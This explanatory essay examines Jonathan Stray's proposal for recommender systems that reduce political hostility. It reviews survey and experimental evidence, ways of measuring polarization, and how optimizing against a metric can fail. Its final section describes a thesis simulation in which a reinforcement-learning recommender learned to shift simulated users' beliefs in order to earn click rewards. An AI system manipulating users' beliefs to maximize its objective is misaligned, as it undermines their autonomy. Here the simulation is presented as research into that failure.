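# Jonathan Stray's "Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize"

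## What the paper argues and what it means by depolarization

Jonathan Stray's *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* is about how social media feeds and news aggregators could make political conflict less hostile. Recommender systems are software that selects items for each user from a large pool of posts, videos or articles and puts them in order. Stray posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 11 July 2021, with a note that it would appear in the online journal *First Monday* that September, but the journal published it in 2022, in volume 27, number 5.

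Stray came to the question from journalism as well as computing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Jonathan Stray*, a short biography, lists a job as an editor at the Associated Press and a teaching post on Columbia University's joint degree in computer science and journalism. In 2021 Stray was a visiting scholar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, according to CHAI's *Jonathan Stray Interviewed on The Sunday Show* (2021). The computer scientist Stuart Russell leads CHAI, which opened with a 2016 grant of about $5.6 million, described in Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. Its researchers study how to build AI systems that are provably beneficial to people. Stray explained the paper's reasoning at length to Justin Hendrix of the nonprofit Tech Policy Press, in a conversation that Hendrix (2021) published as *Can social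 media help depolarize divided nations?*

Big platforms rank items largely by predicted engagement, as Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri (2023) note in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*. Engagement means the clicks, comments, shares and viewing time an item gets. In a simple version, statistical models estimate how likely a user is to engage with each item in each of these ways. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and shows the items with the highest totals first. With invented weights of 1 for a like and 5 for a comment, a holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. An insult aimed at the other party, with a 10% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a comment, scores 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 and ranks higher, though the user is half as likely to like it.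 Engineers call the quantity a system is built to maximize or minimize its objective function. Real objective functions are more complicated than this one. Stray told Hendrix that every platform by then also used dozens or hundreds of other signals, and that outsiders could not easily tell how much those counted.

### Three meanings of polarization

Stray began the interview by distinguishing several meanings of "polarization." It can refer to politicians, whose votes in Congress split by party. It can refer to opinions about policy, meaning either how far apart the camps are on an issue such as gun control, or how closely opinions on unrelated issues correlate, so that a person's view of climate change predicts their view of abortion. It can also refer to feelings. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side, whatever the two sides disagree about.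 These feelings don't always match the size of the disagreement. Two neighbors may be friendly despite holding opposite views on abortion, or refuse to speak even though they want nearly the same tax rate.

Survey researchers usually measure the feelings with a "feeling thermometer", a question that asks people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55. Ratings like these are plausible, since after the 2024 US election Democrats rated fellow Democrats at 75.9 on average and Republicans rated Democrats at 30.3, according to the *Election 2024 Report*. The gap doesn't show which rating changed. It shrinks from 55 to 40 if the person warms to the other party by 15 points, but also if they cool toward their own party by 15 and like the other party no better.

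Stray gives the feeling thermometer as an example of a measure platforms could monitor. So in this paper, depolarizing mainly means reducing hostility, even if people still disagree about abortion as much as before.

### From cause to remedy

Stray starts from the view that polarization contributes to the erosion of democracy and the slide into violence, and that the political side effects of large recommender systems are therefore a question of peace and security. Stray also concedes, as many critics of the platforms would not, that social media does not seem to be the main driver of polarization in a country as a whole. Stray told Hendrix that plenty of rich countries use it heavily without growing more polarized.

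Stray argues that it still makes sense to intervene in social media because it is a powerful system, whether or not it caused polarization, and is here to stay. If every current company went bankrupt, he reasons, new ones would replace them. But if feeds add little to polarization, removing what they add can achieve little. The case for intervening has to rest partly on feeds doing something useful that they do not do now, such as introducing people to opponents they would find reasonable. Only experiments can settle whether a feed can do that.

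Stray borrows the aim of the intervention from peacebuilding, a profession that grew up after the Second World War to help divided societies move forward without violence. He draws on a tradition within it called conflict transformation, which tries to change how people conduct a conflict, whereas conflict resolution tries to end it. Practitioners of conflict transformation regard conflict as normal and as one of the ways societies improve. Stray's example is democracy, in which people vote "instead of hitting each other with sticks". In the abstract, he describes the aim as "not suppressing or eliminating conflict but moving towards more constructive conflict".

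Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri define "constructive" conflict in a later essay, using a distinction from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe. In antagonistic conflict, people see their opponents as enemies to destroy, while in agonistic conflict they see them as adversaries who have every right to fight for their side. They define destructive conflict as antagonistic conflict between people who dislike each other as groups, and constructive conflict as agonistic conflict about issues. This definition rules out suppressing all conflict on a platform, which the three call authoritarian pacification. It also rules out promoting whichever movement has justice on its side, because that would require a judgment that the platform is not equipped to make and that nobody should want it to make.

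Stray considers three stages at which a platform can act. Moderation determines which content is available, ranking determines who sees it, and the user interface determines how items appear and how people can respond, for instance whether the button under a post reads "like" or "respect".

Stray has the least hope for moderation. Stray told Hendrix that banning all talk beyond some point on the political right would probably not improve the conflict and might not be morally right either. If Facebook tightened its filters to show news from only ten established organizations, most of them would be outlets that the left trusts, and small publishers would disappear along with the fringe. The 2023 essay adds that moderators can act only on posts that break a rule, which leaves out plenty of speech that escalates conflict, such as frightening talk about protecting children.

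Ranking offers more room to reduce polarization. The best-known proposal is exposure diversity, or showing people more content from the other political side. Stray reads the research as showing that this can help a little but under some conditions makes polarization worse. He argues that it can be improved by adding a civility classifier, a model that scores how hostile or constructive a post is, so that people see the other side's most reasonable arguments instead of its insults.

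Stray doubts his own proposal because no platform had tried any such scheme at scale, as far as outsiders knew in 2021, and a design that suits the United States may fail in Azerbaijan, where people fight about other things and trust other sources. (His team has since tested five alternative algorithms on nearly ten thousand volunteers, as Stafford reports in *Another algorithm is possible*.) Since nobody knows which fix will work, the paper's main recommendation is that platforms monitor polarization continuously, judge product changes by it, and perhaps include it in the objective function. In a later version of the abstract, Stray concedes that any metric may do harm once it becomes a target, but still concludes that polarization measures may be necessary to stop optimization from creating conflict as a side effect.

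### How hostility feeds itself

That side effect is plausible because several feedback loops sustain polarization, and a recommender can become part of them without anyone intending it. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri describe the oldest loop, which doesn't depend on computers, drawing on the psychologist Morton Deutsch and the conflict scholars Pruitt and Kim. Harsh words or acts from one side give the other side reason to mistrust it. The mistrustful side expects the worst and responds in kind, which confirms the first side's expectations. People come to treat complicated issues as simple markers of group membership, and militant leaders replace conciliatory ones. Deutsch observed that such a conflict can outlast its original cause.

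Recommenders may add a feedback loop that runs through each user. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, break it into three links. What a user engages with affects what the system shows, which affects what the user thinks, which affects what they engage with next. A person who lingers on posts mocking the other party gets more of them, comes to think worse of that party, and lingers longer. Engineers control only the link from engagement to display, while the other two depend on psychology and society. Researchers have found each link in some settings, though it is usually weak or dependent on context, but Stray and colleagues knew of no study that had shown the full loop operating on a real platform. They also expect the loop to level off, since people have limited hours and also hear from friends and family.

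Writers and politicians create another feedback loop, which may matter more. They watch which posts spread. If divisive posts draw more comments and shares, and these bring wider distribution, then anyone who depends on an audience has an incentive to be more divisive. This affects even people who never open the app, because the newspapers and candidates around them have adapted to this incentive. Peacebuilders call someone who exploits conflict for gain a "conflict entrepreneur". Stray uses the term without blame, and it can fit an activist with an admirable cause. Dividing people is an effective way to engage them, so a system that adjusts itself to raise engagement can arrive at the same tactic by trial and error.

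### Objections to the goal

Hendrix put the moral objection to Stray directly, saying that American democracy was eroding, a white supremacist insurrection had just taken place at the Capitol, and people of color were bearing the harm. Hendrix argued that calling this "polarization" treats a wrong done by some people to others as a quarrel between two sides. Stray accepted nearly all of this and replied with the idea of a "just peace", from studies of how wars should end. A ceasefire is not enough, because the war will start again unless someone deals with the underlying injustices. On this view, peace also matters for justice, since frightened people do not speak freely and a paralyzed government cannot repair much. Stray added that Hendrix had given one side's account, and that somewhat less than half the country had other concerns, which people would have to be able to discuss whether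 or not they proved valid.

This reply works well as a statement of aims but less well as a guide to design, because a feeling thermometer does not measure injustice. A platform could narrow the gap by helping people settle a grievance or by showing fewer posts from those who have one, and the readings might be the same either way. Activists whom Stray counts among the conflict entrepreneurs would have reason to worry about the second method.

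Austin Clyde, then a doctoral student in computer science and a visiting fellow at Harvard, objected to any use of algorithms to reduce polarization. Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, was answering the technologist Aviv Ovadya, not Stray. In the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022), Ovadya had proposed "bridging-based ranking", which favors content likely to build understanding or win approval across a divide. Clyde compared it with mini-publics, in which a varied group of citizens spends several days discussing an issue with trained moderators and experts. These gatherings often reduce polarization, but Clyde thought they were valuable to democracy because people leave with opinions they have thought through and can stand behind. An algorithm that reproduces the change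 in behavior does not involve its users in that deliberation. Clyde also feared for pluralism, because campaigners would have a reason to soften bad news about the climate if softer posts reached more people, and because extreme positions sometimes move a society forward.

The worry about pluralism can be answered. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn say that bridging does not aim to remove conflict, and conflict transformation also assumes that disagreement will last. A badly built system could still punish dissent, but it would then fail by its designers' own standard. Clyde's point that nobody deliberates by scrolling through a rearranged feed is harder to answer, and it is probably best to grant it. But it applies to every feed, including the engagement-based and chronological ones, which Clyde also considered bad for democracy. When Hendrix raised the related charge of an "algorithmic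 nanny state", Stray answered that liberty is one value among several and that no ranking is neutral.

A more damaging objection is empirical. Much of the alarm about affective polarization assumes that people who hate the other party will tolerate attacks on democracy, as Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues (2021) argued in *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms*. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* by changing people's feelings and measuring what else changed. In four of their five experiments, participants played a trust game. One player receives money and may send some to a second player; the experimenters triple the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Every participant was the second player. The first player was presented as a member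 of the other party and randomly assigned to send either a large share or nothing in all three rounds. The researchers made it seem that partisanship explained the choice. In the fifth experiment, they corrected participants' false beliefs about the other party and asked them to reflect on a friendship across party lines.

Broockman and colleagues say they "rewound" the equivalent of three decades of change in affective polarization across 12,341 participants. People who had been treated with trust felt less uncomfortable about dealing with the other party. But their support for democratic norms, on measures that included support for partisan violence, did not change, and neither did their loyalty to their own party's legislators or their support for bipartisanship. The researchers measured only immediate effects and mostly managed to lower hostility, not raise it, so they could not rule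 out slow damage from years of rising dislike. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri describe escalation as a long process, which may be right but makes their claim much harder to test.

Evidence from other countries supports Stray's premise more. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes a nine-country experiment, published in 2026, in which the political scientist Lars Erik Berntzen and colleagues asked people to write down three things they had in common with supporters of the party they liked least. In six of the countries, this warmed feelings by roughly 3 to 10 points. In Britain, Germany, Sweden and Poland, it also increased support for democratic rights, such as the other party's right to stand for election. In Italy, several outcomes got worse. In the United States, feelings warmed by about three points, which was not statistically significant by the usual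 standard, and nothing else changed. Across all nine countries combined, support for aggression against opponents did not change.

The paper starts from the premise that warmer feelings make democracy safer. That link holds in some places but has not been found in the United States, the country Stray and Hendrix mostly discussed. There is even less evidence that warmer feelings reduce violence. Stray also told Hendrix that political hostility was destroying families and leaving people scared to say what they think, which is a simpler reason to care and doesn't depend on what happens to democratic norms.

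## The evidence available in 2021

Stray's proposal depends on platforms being able to create warmer feelings between opponents, but when he wrote the paper, he had no large trial of a depolarizing feed to draw on. He relied on surveys, experiments in which people quit Facebook or saw more from the other side, and small studies of behavior in comment threads. Some of these studies measured opinions and others measured feelings or manners, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

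### Surveys and the filter bubble

On most measures, polarization in the United States grew more among older people, who use social media less, than among younger people, which is evidence against social media being the main cause. In *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) compared age groups on eight measures, from straight-ticket voting to feelings about the parties, mostly using data from a long-running national election survey. On seven of the eight, polarization grew more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39. Affective polarization grew three times as fast in the older group between 1996 and 2016, according to Brown University's *Web use does not account for the rapid growth in political polarization* (2017). Fewer than 40% of the older group got information about the 2016 campaign online,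 compared with more than 75% of the younger group.

This comparison is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that going online makes people angrier, but weaker evidence against indirect effects. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the three economists conceded that polarization among the young could lead media outlets or politicians to take more extreme positions, which would then reach older people too. They thought such spillovers would have to be very large relative to the direct effect for the internet to be the main cause. They are probably right, but a comparison of age groups can hardly detect the pressure that feeds put on writers and politicians, because people of all ages hear the result.

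Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro also compared countries in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2020), using four decades of surveys from nine rich democracies. In the United States, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party grew from 27.0 points in 1978 to 45.9 in 2016. The trend was 4.8 points a decade, which matches the half a point a year that Stray quoted to Hendrix. Ratings of the other party fell by 5.6 points a decade, so growing dislike accounts for all of the widening. Polarization rose less in Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland, and fell in Australia, Britain, Germany, Norway and Sweden.

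The economists tested possible causes with a simple model in which a country's polarization in a given year is, on average, α + βx. Here α is a fixed level for that country, x is the share of people with internet access, and β is the effect of access, assumed to be the same in every country. If β is positive and x rises in every country, polarization should rise in every country, and fastest where x rises fastest. Internet access did rise in all nine countries, but polarization fell in five of them, and access seems to have grown faster in those five. The model's weak point is its assumption that β is the same everywhere. The internet might increase polarization in a country with two hostile parties but have little effect in one with six parties that govern in coalitions. Boxell and colleagues accept that the model is restrictive, but they ask anyone who blames the internet to say which assumption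 fails and why.

Stray used these results to argue that many rich countries have social media without rising polarization. That is correct over the full forty years, but social media has existed for only about half of that time. The trend after 2000 was upward in six of the nine countries. In the expanded version that Boxell and colleagues published after Stray's paper, it was upward in ten of twelve, though only the American rise was statistically significant. The economists point out that digital media can't explain the rapid growth in polarization in the United States and Canada during the 1990s. The country comparison therefore supports the claim that social media is not the main driver, but it doesn't rule out that social media has contributed since the 1990s.

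Other studies concern the "filter bubble", the idea that personalization hides opposing views. Stray told Hendrix that the idea was plausible but seemed to be false. News chosen by algorithms appeared no less ideologically varied than news chosen by people, and those who got most of their news from social media were no more polarized than those who didn't. *Social Media and Political Polarization* (Gentzkow, 2020) describes social media as politically divided but attributes most of the division to users. People on Twitter tend to follow those who share their politics, and a Facebook feed mainly reflects what users and their friends choose to read and share.

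"False" is a little too strong. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from news outlets on the other political side, even when they had subscribed to those outlets. The second half of Stray's claim is also less secure than he made it sound. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* covers many studies in which heavier use of digital media was mostly associated with higher polarization. This doesn't establish a cause, since angry people may spend more time online. But it is consistent with people seeing plenty of the other side online and disliking what they see, in which case showing them more of it would not obviously reduce polarization.

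### What happened when people left Facebook

Surveys can't easily separate the effects of social media from the traits of its users, but experiments can, because researchers choose at random who stops using it. Stray thought two such experiments were the best evidence available on cause and effect.

In the first, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for a month before the 2018 midterm elections. Political polarization fell a little, on what Stray described as a measure of opinions about policy. Affective polarization also fell, but by too little to tell from chance, according to the summary by Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*. The experiment's clearest result was about disagreement over policy, which Stray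 does not set out to reduce, although people often cite the experiment as proof that Facebook makes Americans hate each other.

Asimovic and colleagues ran the second experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the early 1990s. They chose 7 to 14 July 2019, around the annual commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide, when talk about the war is most intense. They recruited Facebook users through advertisements and randomly assigned 556 of them either to deactivate their accounts for the week or to keep using them as usual. A script checked twice a day that the first group stayed off Facebook. At the end, 353 people completed the survey, 159 who had deactivated their accounts and 194 who had not.

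Those who left rated the other ethnic groups lower on a feeling thermometer, by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), although the researchers had predicted that leaving would improve attitudes. The team compared this with the rise in American affective polarization between 1978 and 2016, which was three times as large, at 0.72 standard deviations. Willingness to cooperate with the other groups also seemed to fall, though this was less certain, and people's judgments of the other groups' character hardly changed. Those who left were also less anxious and, as in the American study, knew less about the news.

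People who left Facebook for a week may have become colder toward other ethnic groups because they spent more time with friends and family, who in much of the country share one ethnicity. Asimovic and colleagues used census data to divide participants by how ethnically mixed their towns were. Leaving Facebook clearly worsened attitudes in the more uniform towns but had no detectable effect in the more mixed ones. The team also considered whether Facebook had been full of appeals for reconciliation that week, but most of the posts they read from the most popular news pages emphasized divisions.

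So the most likely explanation is that Facebook gave some people their only everyday contact with the other groups. Stray gave Hendrix much the same explanation, but with more confidence than the study supports. The researchers did not plan the comparison between towns in advance, and a town's ethnic mix is only a rough guide to whom a person meets. More people dropped out of the group that had to leave Facebook, and small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they find. It is also unclear whether those who stayed grew warmer toward the other groups during the week or those who left grew colder.

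Neither experiment isolates the effect of ranking. Someone who deactivates an account loses friends' photos, group chats, news and advertisements along with the algorithm, and fills the time with something else. The result therefore depends on what replaces Facebook, which may be why the two studies found effects in different directions. The Bosnian result is more useful for Stray's purpose because it suggests that a feed can supply contact people lack offline, which a platform could build on.

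### Seeing more of the other side

In 1954, the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups works best when they meet as equals, cooperate, share goals and have the support of authorities. Pettigrew and Tropp combined 515 studies in 2006 and found that contact generally goes with less prejudice. As Asimovic and colleagues point out, Pettigrew and Tropp also concluded that Allport's conditions make this more likely but are not necessary. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri therefore go slightly too far in their 2023 essay when they use the 515 studies to argue that the quality of contact produces the change and mere exposure does not.

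There are better reasons to doubt that the finding carries over to a political feed. People choose their party but not their ethnicity, so they may hold each other more responsible for their party, and contact may soften their attitudes less. Posts also lack the tone of voice and gestures that help people trust each other in person. A bad encounter can worsen relations between groups by reminding people which one they belong to.

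Levy tested exposure directly on Facebook. According to the study's online appendix, 37,494 American adults recruited through advertisements in February and March 2018 took a first survey. Some then received an offer to subscribe to several liberal news outlets, others received the same offer for conservative outlets, and a control group received no offer. Participants could decline. About two months later, 17,635 of them answered a second survey.

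The offers changed which news sites people visited. Those offered outlets from the opposing side viewed the opposing party less negatively afterward, but their political opinions did not measurably change. Stray put the drop in affective polarization at about one point on the thermometer, roughly as much as it rises in the United States over two years, and called it "real, but it's not large". He remembered the trial as lasting one month, but it lasted two.

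The improvement was in how participants said they felt. Levy had also planned to measure behavior, and asked participants whether they would like or share a post about the need to hear both sides of a story. Seeing opposing news did not change their answers. The question may have been a poor measure, since strong partisans and moderates answered it in almost the same way. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of Facebook users' data, then led many participants to withdraw access to their posts, so Levy could not observe what most of them shared.

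An earlier experiment on Twitter is the main evidence that exposure to opposing views can backfire. Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Democrats and Republicans to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organizations on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative one became slightly more liberal, but that change could have been due to chance. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* presents this result as contradicting Levy's.

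The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Bail and colleagues measured opinions on policy, while Levy found a change in feelings about the parties. A Republican could read liberal arguments for a month, become surer that they are wrong, and still come to think of liberals as decent people. The Twitter experiment shows that people don't necessarily move toward the views they are shown, but it doesn't show that exposure increases hostility, which is the outcome that matters most for Stray's argument.

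Stray attributed the mixed results to tone. He told Hendrix that people find it hard to listen to someone hostile, and quoted someone at a peacebuilding conference who had said of online chat spaces that "unmediated chat polarizes". Mediators set rules for a conversation before it starts, but a feed has no mediator. Companies already use software to detect bullying and hate speech, and Stray thought they could turn it into a civility classifier. People would first label real conversations as productive or unproductive, and a model would learn from the labels. Sarcasm and memes would cause errors, as they do in hate speech detection.

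Stray therefore concluded that diversity should go together with civility. This is a sensible guess, and it fits the two experiments, since news articles are usually calmer than partisan tweets. But the experiments also used different platforms, and Levy's participants chose whether to subscribe, while Bail's were paid to follow an account. None of these researchers tested whether civility makes the difference, which would require showing one group polite posts from the other side and another group rude posts making the same arguments.

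### Rules, comments and buttons

A feed can only select civil posts if people write them. Stray gave Hendrix three examples of small changes that seem to encourage this. On one of Reddit's science forums, researchers put a three-line notice at the top of discussions, explaining what was appropriate there and mentioning the 1,200 volunteer moderators. By Stray's account, this nearly halved the number of comments the moderators had to delete. In another study, when a constructive comment was placed first under a news article, readers rated the later comments as better and moderators had to step in less often. In the third example, when a "respect" button replaced the "like" button, more people clicked it on arguments they thought were sound but disagreed with.

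As Stray describes them, these studies all measure conduct, not polarization. Someone who obeys the rules of a science forum may despise the other party as much as before, and most threads there are not about politics. A click on "respect" comes closer to measuring polarization, since it acknowledges an opponent, but it takes little effort and may mean little. The studies are still relevant because they show that online behavior responds to simple design changes, and because better behavior gives everyone else in the thread less to be angry about. But counts of deleted comments do not show whether readers then feel any warmer toward the other side.

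### From small trials to large platforms

Stray had good reason to doubt that his scheme would work on real platforms, partly because the people who take part in experiments are not typical. Asimovic and colleagues suspected that Facebook users who spread ethnic hatred would have no interest in a study run by an American university. A platform in a divided country would most need to influence those users, or at least stop rewarding them.

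A trial also changes what a few participants see while everyone else carries on as before. If Facebook gave civil posts a wider audience for all its users, newspapers and politicians would adjust. They might become more civil, in which case the trial would have underestimated the benefit, or they might learn to write contemptuous posts in polite language. A company can't learn which to expect from an experiment on scattered volunteers.

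A platform also has the problem of deciding who counts as the other side. Levy used a list of 487 news sites, each rated from liberal to conservative based on the declared politics of the Facebook users who shared its articles. This works in a country with two big parties and many people willing to label themselves. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the main divisions are ethnic, a platform would need a different list, made by people who understand the conflict. It would need a separate list for each country and would have to revise them as alliances changed.

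Another difficulty, which became clearer after Stray wrote, is that the effects may not last. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) reports an analysis of 77 treatments from 25 published studies, meant to reduce hostility between American partisans. On average, the treatments improved feelings by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, several times the effect Stray quoted for Levy's trial, but the improvement faded within two weeks. A large effect measured on the day of an experiment may therefore matter less than a small one that lasts for months.

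Scholars often recommend remedies without this kind of evidence. In *What to do about polarization?*, Van Eck, Meyer and Brüggemann (2026) reviewed social science research on polarization and found that researchers' advice on how to depolarize was largely disconnected from their own results. According to a summary of the paper, they examined 89 heavily cited articles published between 2013 and 2023. In 41 of these, the recommendations had no support in the article's own analysis, and in only one were they based on the findings. Many researchers seemed to start from an ideal of democracy as reasoned discussion and to recommend whatever resembled it.

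Stray's proposal to combine diversity with civility is somewhat like this. He ran no experiment for the paper, and having people meet their opponents' most reasonable arguments is close to that ideal. But he presented the proposal as untested, so he was more open about the gap than most of the researchers in the review seem to have been.

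## Measuring polarization and optimizing against it

Stray trusted no particular fix, so he put more weight on a procedure for finding out which fixes work. A platform would regularly survey its users about how they feel toward the other political side, and its managers would consider the answers when deciding whether to keep a product change. Engineers might eventually train a model to predict how a post shifts a particular person's feelings, and use its predictions to rank posts. Stray told Hendrix that this last idea was "kind of a scary thought", but that platforms might be forced into it.

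### From a survey to a ranking formula

The survey could be as short as the feeling thermometer's two questions. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn describe Stray's idea of running the survey inside the platform and linking each answer to the items the user had just seen. If the gap between the two ratings tends to be smaller after a certain kind of post, the platform can count that kind of post as helpful.

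Managers can use the same answers to judge a redesign. They give the new version to a random sample of users, leave the others with the old one, and compare the average gaps. Both groups live through the same elections and scandals, so the news does not distort the comparison. Suppose the gaps have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, roughly the effect Stray quoted for Levy's trial. It would need about 14,000 answers from each group, a small number for a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

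Twitter did something similar with Community Notes, a feature that lets users attach corrections to misleading tweets. According to Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri, the company tried eight ways of ranking the notes and compared them by surveying people on whether they agreed with the misleading tweets and whether they trusted the notes.

Measuring polarization only helps if managers will sacrifice other goals to reduce it. Hendrix brought up a report that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had declined to reduce discord on the site once doing so hurt engagement. Stray replied that Facebook had also once accepted a 5% drop in time spent on its video product to improve a measure of "meaningful social interactions", and that outsiders could not tell how often companies make such trade-offs. He wanted companies to publish something like court proceedings for each change to their ranking,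 with their goals, their data and the reasons for their decision.

Putting polarization into the ranking itself goes much further. The following formula is an illustration and not the paper's own equation:

score = predicted engagement − λ × predicted rise in polarization

Here λ (lambda) is the amount of engagement the company will give up to avoid one unit of polarization. Suppose post A has a predicted engagement of 0.50 and a predicted rise in polarization of 0.40, while post B has 0.40 and 0.10. If λ is 0, the company ignores polarization and A ranks first. If λ is 0.5, A scores 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 and B scores 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, so B ranks first. The two posts tie when 0.50 − 0.40λ = 0.40 − 0.10λ, or λ = 1/3, and B ranks first at any higher value. The company can't find the right λ with a survey, because λ expresses how much the company cares about avoiding polarization.

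The second term in the formula has to predict a causal effect, the difference between how a person would feel after seeing the post and how they would feel without it. A model trained only on survey answers would often learn correlations instead, because militants read militant posts and report cold feelings toward their opponents whether or not the posts made them colder. To isolate the effect of the posts, a platform has to show some at random and compare the people who saw them with those who did not.

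### Why Stray would go that far

Stray found the idea of optimizing against polarization scary, but he considered it because "what you don't specify is left up to chance". A system that maximizes engagement may learn by trial and error to stoke conflict, as human conflict entrepreneurs do on purpose. Stray told Hendrix that the easiest way to get people involved in politics is to push them toward extreme positions, because then they are frightened and care a lot.

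There is decent evidence that people learn from feeds that divisive content spreads. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri report that Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook in 2018 that his company's most divisive material was spreading furthest, which gave it a reason to make more. Peretti blamed an algorithm change that favored comments and reshares. But this is evidence about publishers responding to a ranking formula, and it doesn't show that the software learned to choose divisive posts.

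Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, was also unconvinced by the widely read arguments for worrying about recommenders in general. He wrote in a 2021 online discussion that he did not know whether there was a major problem, but he did not doubt that people could eventually build tools for persuasion if they set out to. Both views matter for Stray's proposal, because a feed that optimizes against polarization is a tool for changing how people feel, and the side effect it would fix may be small.

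### Too few answers and too many posts

Most users will not answer a survey about everything they see. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest in *Bridging Systems* that platforms survey a small share of users and train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps, but the predictions depend on the quality of the survey answers. People who agree to take surveys may differ from those who don't, and the same question may draw different answers when translated.

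The bigger problem is working out which posts are responsible, because a survey that can detect the effect of redesigning the whole feed can't detect the effect of a single post. A person's feelings about the other party come from years of experience, and they may have scrolled past hundreds of posts since they last answered. Suppose one post shifts the gap by a hundredth of a point. That effect is 100 times smaller than the one considered before, so under the same assumptions, detecting it takes 10,000 times as many answers, or about 140 million from people who saw the post and as many from people who did not. Surveying the same people before and after would lower these figures, but they would still be far too high.

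A model could get around this by pooling posts of the same kind and learning, for instance, that sneering posts about immigration tend to widen the gap. It would then score each post by its type, which works only if the post is typical. Ovadya and Thorburn expect that platforms will mostly have to rely on such rules of thumb. They find "diverse approval" the most promising. It favors posts that people on both sides like, and a platform can calculate it for every post without a survey. But somebody still has to show that posts with diverse approval make people feel better about each other.

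Polarization is also hard to measure and optimize against because companies usually want to decide on a product change within weeks, while hostility builds over years and the benefits of depolarizing treatments tend to fade within two weeks. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists optimization for long-term outcomes and causal inference among the field's open problems. Stray was its lead author, so he evidently did not think his depolarization paper had solved them.

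### What happens when the measure becomes the target

The caution about metrics that Stray added to the published abstract is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people or machines aim for it.

For example, if λ is 1 in the formula above, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.30. A third post, C, is a courteous essay suggesting that the other party's voters are a danger to children. Because the model was trained mostly on rude posts, it predicts that C will raise polarization by only 0.05, when the true figure is 0.50. C's predicted engagement is 0.45, so it scores 0.40 and ranks first, but with the true polarization figure it would score −0.05 and rank last. A ranking system chooses from thousands of posts, so it will tend to select those whose harm the model underestimates. Raising λ gives these errors more weight. Writers who notice which posts escape the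 penalty will then produce more of them.

A platform could mistake other failures for success. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that puppy videos win approval from both sides but do nothing for political discussion. A thermometer gap also shrinks when people stop caring about politics, since someone with no feelings about either party rates both the same. Ovadya and Thorburn also cite a study in which a treatment reduced people's animosity toward the other party but increased their support for partisan violence. A platform that measured only the thermometer gap would have adopted that treatment.

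They recommend using a broad set of measures, which would have caught this case. The difficulty remains, because a company that combines eight measures into one objective has to choose eight weights instead of one, and the software can still exploit whatever all eight miss.

In 2021 Stray thought that polarization measures might have to go into the objective function, but by 2023 he was mainly arguing for using them to check on it, which seems to be the right use for them. In their 2023 essay, he, Iyer and Puig Larrauri say that an imperfect metric can be useful as long as platforms don't optimize a model strongly for it. They think the best-supported remedy is to give comments, shares and viewing time less weight where these signals reward division. This removes an incentive for hostile posts, and platforms don't have to predict how any post will affect people's feelings.

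### A recommender that learned to change minds

Sparr's 2022 master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, uses a simulation to illustrate what can go wrong even when the objective sounds harmless. The simulation uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Each simulated user has a belief between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right), and each post has a slant on the same scale. Users are most likely to click on posts close to their own belief.

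Posts also change users' beliefs. The size and direction of the change depend mainly on d(1 − d²), where d is the post's slant minus the user's belief. For a user at −0.2, a post at 0.3 gives d = 0.5 and a value of 0.375, so the user moves toward it. A post at 1 gives d = 1.2 and a value of about −0.53, so the user moves away from it, further left. Sparr based this movement away on the Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues.

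The software's only inputs were which of seven categories of posts it had recommended and which ones the user had clicked on. Sparr did not tell it what users believed or reward it directly for changing their beliefs. The depolarizing version earned a point for each click on a lean-left, center or lean-right post, and nothing for clicks on more partisan ones. It learned to earn more points by shifting users' beliefs. With users on the far right, it first recommended a variety of posts, then ordinary right-wing ones until the users had shifted enough to click on lean-right ones. By the end, the beliefs of the 1,000 test users had clustered around −0.25 and 0.25.

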